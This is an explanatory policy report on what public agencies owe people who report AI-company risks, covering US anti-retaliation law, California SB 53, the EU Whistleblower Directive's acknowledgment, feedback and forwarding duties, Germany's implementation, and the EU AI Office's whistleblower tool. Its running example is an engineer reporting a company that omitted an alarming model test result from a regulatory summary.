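# How agencies must respond to AI whistleblower reports

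## What a recipient agency can owe a whistleblower

A whistleblower is a person, usually an employee, who reports illegal, unethical or dangerous conduct to someone able to act on it. Many start with a manager. Others go to a public body, either first or after telling a manager. This might be a financial regulator, a safety inspectorate or an attorney general (in the United States, the chief law officer of a state or of the federal government). The public body that receives the report is the recipient agency, which EU law calls a "competent authority" and British law a "prescribed person". Its obligations vary widely between statutes. It may have to confirm that it received the report, investigate, keep the reporter's name secret and explain the outcome, or it may be free to take no action.

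Researchers know more about whistleblowers than about the agencies that receive their reports. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, assembled cases from 1978 to 2020 to help governments design an office for AI reports. The paper studies only how such an office can attract tips, but its cases are also relevant to how the office should process them. In at least 40 percent of the cases, the whistleblower had to overcome a lack of trust that anyone would act on the report. Half of the first tips went to someone outside the organisation, as did more than 80 percent of the last ones, so a company's own managers may well have heard about a problem before the agency does. The sample contains only famous cases in which the tip eventually succeeded, which seriously limits what it can show about reports that agencies receive but never act on.

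### Two kinds of law

Most whistleblower law binds the employer. Anti-retaliation law forbids a company to fire, demote or harass an employee for reporting, and gives the employee a way to recover the job or the lost pay. Legislators have given less attention to rules about what the agency that receives a report must do with it. This is true even of advice from people who want stronger laws. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators, mainly covers whom the law should protect, for saying what, and at what cost to the employer in six of its seven parts, and covers the agency's side in about half a page at the end.

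GAO's *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by the audit office of the US Congress, shows that an agency may take reports without having the power to protect the people who make them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, invites tips from the public but has no statutory authority to protect tipsters from retaliation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety agency, enforces the anti-retaliation provisions of more than 20 federal statutes, some of which cover reports made to other agencies. But it has no authority to take up a complaint from someone whose employer punished her for going to the FTC. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, can penalise a company that retaliates but cannot reverse a firing.

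An employee can therefore win her retaliation case without anyone investigating what she reported. OSHA recorded 891 outcomes favourable to complainants in fiscal year 2023, of which 868 were settlements and 23 were findings that the employer had probably retaliated. These figures concern jobs and pay, and do not show whether anyone dealt with the underlying hazard or fraud. Some of the statutes also contain a "kick-out" provision, which lets the complainant take the employer to federal court if the Secretary of Labor has not issued a final decision within a set time, typically 180 or 210 days. This gives the employee a remedy for agency delay in her dispute with the employer, but it does not empower a judge to order an agency to investigate the danger.

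The main federal proposal on AI insiders, the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, is also an anti-retaliation bill. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would create employment protections and was still pending in November 2026.

### The life of a report

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company runs dangerous-capability tests, which measure whether a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. One run gives an alarming result. The company repeats the test with different settings, gets a milder result, and sends the regulator a summary that leaves out the alarming run. The engineer writes to tell a public agency that her employer has withheld a test result.

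An agency's first step is intake, when it receives and logs the whistleblower's report. In Britain, the whistleblower must choose the correct body from a list, the UK government's *Whistleblowing*, where broadcasting complaints, for example, fall under the communications regulator Ofcom. California's attorney general runs a general hotline and refers callers' reports to the appropriate authority. A report may go no further than intake if it reaches an office that has no power over AI companies.

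An acknowledgment is the agency's notice to the whistleblower that it has received the report. The EU Whistleblower Directive requires it within seven days. Without an acknowledgment, the whistleblower cannot tell whether the report was lost or ignored.

Staff then triage the reports, sorting them by credibility, seriousness and jurisdiction to decide which get their time. The SEC and the US tax authority, which both pay awards for useful information, receive large numbers of submissions that do not qualify for one, and GAO found that handling these can delay the good ones. The engineer's report could fail at triage because the person reviewing it cannot tell an alarming test score from an ordinary one.

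If the agency does not reject the report, it makes an inquiry, meaning it tries to find out whether the report is true. Inquiry is one part of follow-up, which covers any action the recipient takes to assess a report and deal with the breach, including closing the case. In the UK government's guidance for British recipients, *Whistleblowing for prescribed persons*, follow-up ranges from a single call to the whistleblower to a large investigation of the organisation. An inquiry is particularly damaging when the agency's questions to the company about the missing run include details that only the engineer or a close colleague could have supplied.

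Feedback means telling the whistleblower what the agency has done or plans to do, and why. In the EU, agencies must generally give it within three months. Feedback also helps the agency, since the engineer who made the report may be the only person willing to point out that the company has handed over the wrong logs.

An agency can close a report after substantiating it (finding it true in whole or in part), after finding it false, or without reaching an answer. Problems arise when the records don't distinguish reports that staff closed for lack of time from those they closed because the claim was wrong.

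Published statistics let outsiders see patterns across reports. Ganz and Koch want agencies to publish anonymised figures on how many cases they receive, how each ends and how long it takes. Such figures mislead if they leave out reports that nobody read. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, for instance, the attorney general's periodic account covers the AI employee reports that the office has "reviewed".

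The last thing an agency can owe a whistleblower is outside review, in which a court, a legislature, an auditor or an inspector general (an independent office inside a US agency that audits and investigates it) examines how the agency handled the reports it received. Review fails if the reviewer cannot see the records. The California Legislature's *CA SB53*, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, exempts employee reports from the state's public records act. The exemption helps hide the engineer's name, but it also stops a journalist from checking what became of her report.

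### Four strengths of obligation

At each of these stages the agency's obligation may be strong or weak, and it helps to distinguish four strengths.

The strongest obligation an agency can owe a whistleblower is a statutory duty that a court can enforce. The statute requires the agency to act once a report meets a stated threshold, and a whistleblower whom the agency ignores can ask a judge to compel it to act. If the required act is an inquiry, the agency has a full duty to investigate rather than only the power to do so. In the United States, such duties have to overcome courts' general reluctance to second-guess enforcement discretion, which is an agency's legal freedom to decide which possible violations to pursue.

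A statutory duty may be worded just as firmly but carry no remedy, which leaves the whistleblower no way to make the agency comply. The California hotline is a plausible example. State law directs the attorney general to refer calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, details the employee's remedies against the employer but lists none against an attorney general who fails to refer a call. Unless a court were willing to intervene under general law, compliance would depend on the attorney general's good faith.

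An agency's own written procedure is weaker still. The EU AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces parts of the EU's AI Act, has "documented internal procedures" for protecting whistleblowers' identities. Such a procedure sets out what staff must do, and an auditor can check the agency's conduct against it. But the agency can ordinarily rewrite it, and a whistleblower will usually struggle to base a legal claim on it.

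Under pure discretion, an agency decides for itself whether to act on a report. Britain has come close to this in deciding whether to investigate. The National Audit Office's *The role of prescribed persons* (2015) found that the legislation did not specify what the role involved, and that prescribed persons did not have to investigate every concern. The UK government's more recent *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain* drew on 35 interviews and six focus groups with whistleblowers, employers, recipients and lawyers. The suggestions in its appendices, the UK government's *Appendices A to K*, still include requiring prescribed persons to investigate and setting common standards for how they respond.

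An agency's duties to a whistleblower can be stronger at one stage than at another. Regulations from 2017 require most British prescribed persons to publish an annual report on the disclosures they receive. An agency may therefore have to count a disclosure that it has no general duty to investigate.

There is a serious case for leaving agencies some discretion, because staff time is finite, many tips are worthless, and an agency that had to investigate every tip would investigate most of them badly. But whistleblowers take a large risk without being promised anything in return. Employers retaliated in 57 to 67 percent of the cases that Beri and Baker collected, though famous cases like these may well be worse than average. Making a duty to follow up enforceable would not settle the argument, because much depends on what counts as follow-up. If one phone call is enough, a court enforcing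 that duty cannot require the agency to do more.

### Why AI reports are hard for a recipient

An agency that receives a tip about fraud can usually ask for the financial records, and it employs people who can read them. To test the engineer's claim, however, the agency would need the logs of both runs, the settings, and perhaps access to the model, all of which the company holds. It would also need someone able to judge the company's explanation, which might be honest. The alarming run may have had a software fault that the repeat corrected, or the new settings may have made the model look weaker than it is. A lawyer with no technical help would struggle to tell which happened.

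Ganz and Koch therefore put technical expertise first among an agency's needs. LawAI makes the same point about California's attorney general and the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives companies' own incident reports. New York has begun to address this need. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes a unit that will enforce AI laws and supply technical expertise to investigations across the attorney general's office. The unit was announced on 17 November 2026 and is too new to have a track record.

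Few people see such evidence, which makes the reporter easier to identify. If five employees knew about the alarming run, a letter from the agency that mentions it narrows the search to those five. LawAI expects that companies will often be able to work out who sent an anonymous internal report, especially where only a limited group may use the channel. A report made outside the company carries the same risk once the agency begins asking questions.

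A whistleblower may also report a company that has broken no rule. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a right to warn the public about advanced AI. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts their complaint that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report violations, while the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The lack of a violation is as much a problem for the recipient agency, whose powers generally depend on a breach, as it is for the employee, although accounts usually focus on the employee.

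The engineer may or may not be reporting a violation of the law. SB 53 requires the largest developers to send the state summaries of certain risk assessments and forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If omitting the alarming run makes the summary misleading in that sense, she has reported a violation, and the attorney general can enforce the law. But if the run took place after the summary was due, or revealed a danger outside the statute's definition of catastrophic risk, the company may have withheld nothing that it had to hand over, even though the model is just as dangerous. In that situation, on LawAI's reading, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, an explainer from September 2026, describes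 a similar gap in the companies' own duties: a developer that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly if the discovery involves no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or sector-specific trigger. The engineer may not know whether she is reporting a violation, and the agency has to work that out during triage, before it has seen the evidence.

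### Who can receive an AI report at the end of 2026

In the European Union, the AI Office takes reports from people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose AI models. In California, SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the attorney general or to a "federal authority". Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out that the statute does not tie this term to particular agencies. On 17 September 2026, New York's attorney general publicly asked AI workers for reports (Gurrieri, 2026, *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*). At the US federal level, a whistleblower can go to an existing agency that covers the problem: the SEC if a company has misled investors about its AI, the FTC if it has deceived consumers, or the Justice Department if it may have committed a crime.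 In Britain, whistleblowers choose a prescribed person based on the subject of their report.

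## Deadlines and follow-up duties under the EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU Whistleblower Directive sets out what an authority must do for a whistleblower at each stage, from acknowledgment to the final outcome. Most of these rules are in Article 11 of the consolidated text, EUR-Lex's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019). A directive binds the member states, and each must write its content into national law. Article 11 therefore obliges each state to ensure that its authorities do certain things, rather than binding the authorities directly. A state may give whistleblowers more than Article 11 requires, but not less.

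The EU's AI Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. However, Article 5 of the Directive defines a competent authority as a national one, so Article 11 does not bind the AI Office, which has its own procedures. The engineer who knows about the missing test run benefits from Article 11 if she reports to a national authority.

The Directive also covers some dangers that break no rule outright. Under Article 5, a breach includes conduct that defeats the object or purpose of a rule, and a whistleblower may report reasonable suspicions as well as breaches that are very likely to occur. If the company repeated the test only to leave out the first result, the engineer might have a breach to report even though the company had filed everything the rule literally required. A danger that no EU rule addresses is outside the Directive, though national law may go further.

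### What an authority must do with a report

Each state must designate the authorities that receive reports and give them "adequate resources", but the Directive sets no staffing level or budget. Staff who handle reports must have specific training in doing so. The Directive does not require them to have expertise in the subjects of the reports.

The authority must acknowledge a report within seven days unless the whistleblower explicitly asks it not to, or the authority reasonably believes that an acknowledgment would endanger the protection of her identity. If she wrote from her work email account, for example, the reply would arrive on a server that her employer controls.

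The authority must then "diligently follow up" on the report. It must give the whistleblower feedback within a reasonable time, up to three months, or six in "duly justified cases". According to the Directive's preamble, the nature and complexity of the subject can justify the longer period, and a dispute over how a company tested an AI model would often qualify. If the report leads to an investigation, the authority must also tell the whistleblower the final outcome, following the procedures in national law. Article 11 sets no deadline for doing so.

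An authority that has no power over the reported breach must pass the report to one that does, securely and within a reasonable time, and must tell the whistleblower without delay that it has done so. Where EU or national law provides for it, an authority must also send the information to the relevant EU body, which is one way a report made in a member state could reach the AI Office. This forwarding duty may matter more for AI reports than the deadlines, because an engineer cannot easily tell whether a missing test result is a matter for a product safety authority, a data protection authority or the AI Office. The Directive makes the authority responsible for redirecting a misdirected report, whereas in Britain the engineer must choose the right recipient herself.

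Article 14 requires authorities to review their procedures at least once every three years, taking account of their own experience and that of other authorities. It does not require an outside reviewer or publication, so an authority can comply by reviewing its own procedures in private.

### What the three-month deadline covers

The three-month limit applies to giving feedback, not to finishing an investigation. Under Article 5, in the text on EUR-Lex, feedback may concern action that is only "envisaged", so a plan is enough if the authority gives its grounds. If the engineer reports on 1 March, the authority could write at the end of May that it intends to ask the company for the logs of both runs, because her account is specific and the logs would help settle the matter. That letter would meet the deadline even if nobody had yet contacted the company, and the investigation could then take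 two years.

The Directive's articles apply the time limit of three months, extendable to six, only to feedback. They also create a separate duty to report the final outcome, which would be nearly pointless if every investigation had to end before the feedback deadline. But a whistleblower's lawyer could cite the preamble, which gives follow-up and feedback the same timeframe and so suggests that the authority should at least have begun work by the deadline.

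Article 11 does not say when the period begins for reports to authorities. For reports inside a company, Article 9 counts the three months from the acknowledgment or, if the company sent none, from the end of the seven days it had to send one. Counting from the report instead would move the deadline by only about a week, but a whistleblower who intends to go public as soon as it passes should allow for the difference.

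Article 5 of the Directive lists closure of the procedure as an example of follow-up, alongside investigation and prosecution. An authority could therefore claim to have followed up on the engineer's report by reading it, finding too little evidence and closing the file. The better reading is that closure counts only if the authority first took some step to assess whether the report was accurate, because the definition gives every listed action that purpose. The requirement to follow up "diligently" also supports this reading. But the Directive does not oblige an authority to request documents, interview a witness or find an expert who can read test logs. A whistleblower whose report was never opened would have a good case against the authority, but a short and incompetent inquiry would be hard to challenge.

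### Closing reports and putting serious ones first

The Directive gives states optional ways to reduce their authorities' workload. A state may let an authority close a report, after due assessment, if the breach is clearly minor. It may also let an authority close a repetitive report that adds no meaningful new information to one already dealt with, unless new facts or a change in the law justify a different response. In either case, the authority must notify the whistleblower of its decision and the reasons for it. The authority must also give reasons when it closes a report for lack of evidence, because the closure is then the follow-up, and feedback must include the grounds for follow-up.

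When many reports arrive, a state may let its authorities prioritize serious breaches and breaches of essential provisions. The feedback deadlines still apply to the other reports. Article 11 does not separately require the authority to tell a whistleblower that her report has a low priority, though she should receive feedback within six months.

These options make sense for a busy office, but they could work against reports about AI testing. The preamble lists failures to meet documentation and notification duties among its examples of less important breaches, and AI laws impose many such duties. A triage officer with no technical background could mistake the engineer's complaint about an omitted result for a paperwork fault. Whether it is one depends on what the omitted result showed, which only an inquiry can establish. If a second employee reported the same omission after the authority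 had closed the first report, an officer might treat it as a repeat, although independent confirmation ought to count as meaningful new information.

### Going public when an authority fails to act

Under Article 15, a whistleblower who makes information public keeps the Directive's protection against retaliation if she first reported to an authority and "no appropriate action" was taken within the three or six months the authority had to give feedback. She does not need to have reported inside the company first.

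Article 15 makes the feedback deadline a deadline for action as well. An authority that writes on the last day to announce a plan has given feedback, but it may not have taken appropriate action, and the whistleblower may then be free to publish. According to the preamble, appropriateness is judged objectively and is linked to the authority's obligation to assess the allegations and end any breach. A decision that the breach was clearly minor can be appropriate, so the whistleblower cannot rely on Article 15 merely because she disagrees with the result.

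A whistleblower who hears nothing from an authority may not know whether she would be protected if she went public. If the authority opened an inquiry but didn't tell her, it broke the feedback rule but arguably took appropriate action, and the condition in Article 15 concerns action. People who go public without first reporting to an authority need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the circumstances justified it, but the article has no such wording for disclosure after a failed report. Read literally, it could deny protection to a whistleblower who reasonably but wrongly concluded that a silent authority had done nothing. A court might well be more generous, since the authority caused the mistake. The whistleblower may not even know which deadline applies, because Article 11 does not expressly require the authority to tell her that it is taking six months.

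Article 15 lets a whistleblower go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it risks irreversible damage. She can also do so if reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation or offer a low prospect of dealing with the breach effectively, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence. An engineer could argue that the prospect is low when nobody at the authority can read the test logs. But the low prospect must result from "the particular circumstances of the case", and a general shortage of expertise does not fit those words well.

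Article 15 is a weak sanction on the authority. The prospect of publicity gives officials some reason to act on time, but only if they think the whistleblower is willing to speak publicly. If she does, most of the harm falls on her and the company, because she gives up her anonymity and the company may lose secrets and reputation. Thuesing made this objection to Germany's whistleblower bill in a statement to the German parliament, using an invented case. In it, the responsible office misses the three- or six-month deadline, partly because it lost some letters internally. The whistleblower goes to a tabloid, which prints allegations against a board member of the company. The allegations prove unfounded, but the company has already ended the board member's contract to avoid unrest in the capital market.

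Thuesing's whistleblower wanted to harm the board member, so the example is less typical than it might seem. The Directive protects only people who had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true, and it requires penalties for those who knowingly report falsehoods. The objection is stronger when the whistleblower is honest but mistaken. An executive could then lose a job because a public office misplaced a letter, and the office would pay nothing.

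The Directive prescribes no penalty for an official who leaves the engineer's report unread. Article 23 does require states to penalise anyone who hinders reporting, retaliates against a whistleblower, brings vexatious proceedings against her or breaches the duty to keep her identity confidential. An official who reveals the engineer's name may therefore face a penalty, so a cautious official has some reason to ask the company fewer questions.

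### Germany's version and others

Germany's whistleblower protection act, published in the federal law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2023), is more specific than the Directive about the duty to inquire. It created a general reporting office at the Federal Office of Justice and separate channels at the financial regulator BaFin and the Federal Cartel Office. All three must acknowledge a report within seven days, with the same two exceptions as in the Directive. They must then check whether the report falls within the act. If it does, they must check whether it is well founded and take appropriate follow-up measures. An office that closed such a report without considering its substance would violate the act, though the act does not specify how thorough the check must be.

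The Directive leaves the handling of anonymous reports to each state, and German law imposes weaker duties for them. The offices "should" process anonymous reports but have no general duty to build channels that accept them. This is a significant limitation for AI employees, who are often easy to identify.

The federal office does not necessarily investigate a report itself. Kölbel (2025), in *Die Institutionalisierung externen Whistleblowings in Deutschland durch die externe Meldestelle des Bundes*, a study of its first year and a half, describes it as a central recipient that passes reports on to other bodies. The whistleblower therefore does not have to find the right regulator. But if the office forwards the engineer's report, the quality of the technical inquiry depends on the staff of another authority. She also has a reason not to go to that authority directly, because according to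 Kölbel, the act does not protect people who report to the police, a prosecutor or an ordinary supervisory authority. They fall under older case law, which generally protects only those who first tried to resolve the problem internally.

The act entitles the federal office to the staff and equipment it needs. The government's bill, published by the German Bundestag, estimated that the office would need 29.5 posts and cost about €5.0 million in the first year. In early 2025 the office had 11 full-time posts. Kölbel found that a head and 13 other people shared them, and that only seven of those 13 were desk officers. The estimate may have been too high, since reporting offices often receive fairly few reports, but the office still had little more than a third of the planned posts.

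Some other states have done less. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024), a report on how states wrote the Directive into their own law, one state excludes follow-up on breaches more than two years old. A few states' laws do not make clear enough which authorities are competent. About half of the states incorrectly transposed the duty to forward misdirected reports. Some imposed it only on certain authorities, while others omitted the requirement to forward reports securely and within a reasonable time, or the requirement to inform the whistleblower promptly. In a state with such a gap, an office that received an engineer's report by mistake could fail to forward it without breaking national law.

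The Commission found that around half of the national laws covered anonymous reports. Most of these laws required authorities to accept and follow up on such reports, but a few relaxed the rules on acknowledgment, feedback or follow-up. In the Commission's view, a state that requires authorities to accept anonymous reports must also require them to handle those reports like any others.

### Taking an authority to court

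The Directive contains no procedure by which a whistleblower can force an authority to act, so any remedy has to come from national law. Germany provides at least a route to court. According to EDEKA's *Hinweise zu § 13 Abs. 2 HinSchG*, a notice to the supermarket group's staff about external reporting, disputes over the federal office's decisions to close a case go to the administrative court in Cologne, with no objection procedure beforehand.

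A case in Bremen shows how a whistleblower might use such a route. A school administrator reported a data protection breach to the education department's internal reporting office. He said an official in the department had emailed him about rumours he was supposedly spreading and copied the email to his superior and his daughter's school. The office replied that it had looked into the report, found no breach and closed it. When he asked to see the file, the department refused, and he sued.

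The administrative court in Bremen (Verwaltungsgericht Bremen, 2026) ordered the department to let the whistleblower see the file on his report. German law gives the parties a right of access to the file when someone reports to an external authority, and the court extended that right to internal offices run by public bodies. It reasoned that he needed the file to check whether the office had handled his report properly. He could also challenge the feedback in court, because it ended the procedure and was therefore an administrative act, an official decision with direct legal effect. This reasoning should help people who report to an external authority at least as much, since the right of access applies to them directly.

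The ruling gave the administrator access to his file, but the court did not decide whether the office had investigated properly and did not order it to investigate again. The court allowed an appeal because it considered the question of file access to be of fundamental importance. The judgment came a year after his report, which would be far too late for an engineer worried about a model that her employer is about to release.

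The case also does not settle what happens when an authority never replies. The EDEKA notice and the Bremen judgment both concern reports that an office has closed. A whistleblower who hears nothing has no closing decision to challenge and would have to look for a remedy in general administrative law. German law comes closer than the Directive to a follow-up duty that a court can enforce, but it most clearly protects people who have already received an answer.

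### What evaluators have found

Evaluators have learned much more about national laws than about how authorities handle reports. The European Commission compared national laws with the Directive but did not examine how they were applied, because the laws were too new and it lacked meaningful information. Only three member states had adopted complete laws and notified the Commission of them by the 17 December 2021 deadline, and the Commission opened proceedings against the other 24.

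Several of the defects it found affect which reports reach an authority. Some states' definitions left out conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, the part an AI engineer might need most. Others omitted reasonable suspicions. The Directive lets whistleblowers choose freely between reporting internally and going straight to an authority, but several states required them to report internally first or allowed direct reports only in specific circumstances. Several also failed to transpose the circumstances in which Article 15 permits immediate public disclosure, which weakens the already limited pressure that publicity puts on authorities.

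The Directive required the Commission to report by 17 December 2025 on how the Directive had functioned. In 2024 the Commission promised this report "no later than 2026". Nowers and Terracol say in *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (2026) that the evaluation began with a consultation that opened in August 2025. Its questionnaire closed on 22 April 2026, four months after the Directive's deadline for the report.

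All 27 member states have passed laws to implement the directive, but Whistleblowing Monitor considered none of them fully compliant in its *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026). Several states incurred significant fines for passing their laws late. As of April 2026, the Commission had taken no enforcement action over defects in the content of national laws, such as provisions that let authorities keep misdirected reports, although its website says it will open proceedings where necessary.

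*Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive*, by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, drew on surveys and discussions during visits to five countries. It found that the Directive had generally brought clearer legal frameworks, stronger reporting channels and better cooperation between institutions, but that major gaps remained in practical implementation. This is useful evidence of what the people involved think, but it cannot show how often authorities miss a deadline or close a report without an inquiry.

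The EESC also called for systematic data on procedures, outcomes and follow-up. The annual statistics that states are to send the Commission under Article 27 are too limited for this. They cover the number of reports, the resulting investigations and their outcomes, but not whether authorities acknowledged reports within seven days or gave feedback within three months.

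## The EU AI Office's whistleblower channel

The AI Office supervises companies that build general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their products. On 24 November 2025, the European Commission opened the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, an online channel that lets insiders report to the Office anonymously, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025).

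### Who can use the tool and what the Office promises

The tool is open to people with a professional connection to an AI provider. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can report on providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models and on some AI systems. A model is the trained AI itself, while a system is a product that uses it, such as a chatbot.

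*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, determines which systems the AI Office supervises. The Office alone supervises systems that a company builds on its own model or on a model from the same corporate group, and AI in the very largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise some systems of the first type, including those in critical infrastructure and those that police forces, border authorities or financial institutions provide. If the engineer's employer runs a chatbot on its own model, the Office will normally supervise both the chatbot and the model. If an unrelated firm builds a recruitment tool on that model, a national authority supervises the tool and the Office supervises only the model.

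The Office also invites reports on "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", as quoted in AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, supports insiders at AI companies and advised the Office on the channel's policies. It expects the Office to assess a concern and give feedback even if nobody has broken the law. This would help an engineer who cannot tell whether the missing test run is a violation, but the Office's power to act still depends on the AI Act.

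A whistleblower can write in any official EU language and attach documents. She can follow her report's progress and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving her name. For example, the Office could ask an engineer which settings changed between two runs, which it could not do if she had sent an unsigned letter. According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties.

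The Office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days, to say within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the case, and to give feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. Seven working days take at least nine calendar days, so the confirmation may come later than the Directive allows for national authorities. But the Office's commitment on competence is stricter than the Directive, which sets no specific number of days for telling whistleblowers that they have contacted the wrong authority.

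### Whether the deadlines bind the Office

Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them. A whistleblower could argue that anyone who receives reports under the Act, including the Commission, must therefore follow Article 11 of the Directive and meet its deadlines. In support, they could point out that the Act is a regulation, so it applies directly, without national legislation, and that Article 87 covers reporting as well as protection.

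The text of the Directive on EUR-Lex contradicts this argument. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive as it stands, and Article 11 of the Directive covers only national authorities. The Directive deals with EU bodies separately in Article 6(4), which protects people who report to an EU body under the same conditions as people who report externally. That provision would be unnecessary if EU bodies already counted as competent authorities.

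The Directive therefore protects whistleblowers who report to the AI Office, but the Office's deadlines are only commitments in its own procedure. If the Office misses a deadline, they could complain to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in EU institutions but cannot order them to act.

The Office's silence could also leave her less well protected if she went public. Article 15 protects a whistleblower who publishes after an external report leads to no appropriate action, and the Directive defines an external report as one made to a competent authority. Article 6(4) may give someone who reports to the AI Office the same protection as someone who reports externally, but it is unclear whether this covers later publication. A cautious whistleblower could send the same report to a competent national authority, though more people would then see it. Koivula and Koch, in an overview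 of the Directive and the AI Act written before the tool opened, expected the strongest protections to come from reporting through national authorities, which could then refer cases to EU bodies.

### Protection before and after 2 August 2026

For the tool's first eight months, people could use it to report breaches of the AI Act, but the Directive did not yet explicitly protect them for doing so. Critics objected that this exposed early whistleblowers to retaliation. The Commission acknowledged the gap and pointed to the tool's strong encryption, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*. But encryption does not stop an employer from using the Office's questions to work out who sent a report.

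AIWI argued that the gap was smaller than it looked because the Directive already covered breaches of product safety law, and AIWI considers the AI Act a product safety law. Pingen summarises the Commission's narrower position that whistleblowers could already have protection in certain cases involving product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security, but not automatically for a breach of the AI Act. The disagreement now matters mainly to people who reported during those months.

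Since 2 August 2026, the Directive has explicitly covered reports of AI Act breaches. If an employer dismisses or demotes a covered whistleblower, it must show that the decision was unrelated to her report. Koivula and Koch warn that some member states may be slow to update their national laws to match, which matters because whistleblowers ordinarily bring retaliation claims under national law.

Many of the people best placed to use the tool may have no EU protection. The tool accepts reports from anywhere, but the Directive protects workers from retaliation only if EU law governs their employment relationship. AIWI gives the example of an employee in California, who could report to the Office but without that protection. She might qualify for SEC whistleblower protection if her information showed that the company had materially misled shareholders, though that requires a separate procedure.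 If our engineer works in San Francisco, she depends on American law and on the Office's ability to keep her name secret.

Koivula and Koch also consider it unclear whether the Directive protects someone who reports a risk that comes only from a company's internal use of a model. Companies may use their newest models internally before releasing them, so this uncertainty could affect some of the most urgent reports.

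### What the Office can do with a report

The Office's powers to enforce the rules on GPAI models also began on 2 August 2026. The engineer's report would probably concern Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Office could start with a request for information under Article 91, asking the company for the logs of both runs. If the answer was inadequate, the Office could evaluate the model itself under Article 92, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. An evaluation would be especially useful here because the Office could repeat the disputed test instead of having to decide whether to believe the engineer or the company about the first run.

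If the Office finds a breach, it can demand corrective measures or cut off the company's access to the EU market. It can also fine the company up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive at the software company Veeam, told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a single fine.

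The July 2026 amendments gave the Office further powers over the AI systems it supervises. Its officials can enter a company's premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. These powers cover only premises in the EU, and the amendments grant them for AI systems, not for models as such. An official could not use them to search a Californian laboratory for a model's test logs.

A whistleblower's request does not oblige the Office to use any of these powers. Under the amended Act, it "may" open an investigation into an AI system when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The Office must, however, respond to requests from national market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on the market comply with the law. An authority that has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a breach involving a system under the Office's supervision can ask the Office to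 assess it. The Office must then reply within four months, stating either that it intends to use its powers or why it will not.

A national authority can therefore demand a reasoned answer, but the whistleblower cannot. A whistleblower with a report about an AI system may benefit from persuading a national authority to make the request, even though this takes extra time and the answer will go to that authority. The four-month rule does not cover a complaint solely about how a company tested a model.

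### Complaints and national authorities

The whistleblower tool is one of three channels for reporting to the Office. The other two take complaints from people and companies who give their names. National authorities handle most matters outside the Office's remit.

| Route | Who can use it | What it covers | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider or deployer | GPAI models, and AI systems that the Office supervises | Yes |
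| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the Office supervises | No |
| Downstream-provider channel | Companies that build AI systems on another company's GPAI model | Breaches by the provider of that model | No |
| National market surveillance authority | Any person or organisation | Other AI systems | Depends on national law |

The complaints tool is based on Article 85 of the AI Act, which lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the relevant market surveillance authority. The authority must take the complaint into account in its surveillance work, according to the text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*. This legal duty is weak because an authority can consider a complaint and then do nothing. The European Commission gives complainants a reference number and says it will tell them if the complaint is outside the Office's remit. The tool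 excludes complaints about the duties of model providers, so the engineer could not use it to report the missing test run even if she were willing to give her name.

A company that builds products on the engineer's model could complain through the channel described in the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The company must send a signed form, explain why it qualifies and give the Commission enough information to assess the alleged breach. It may notice that the model behaves worse than its documentation suggests, but it is unlikely to know about a test result that the provider left out.

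It also takes a commercial risk by complaining about a supplier it depends on. According to PPC Land, which examined the channel's privacy statement, the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the file, and the company named in the complaint can get access to the file to defend itself.

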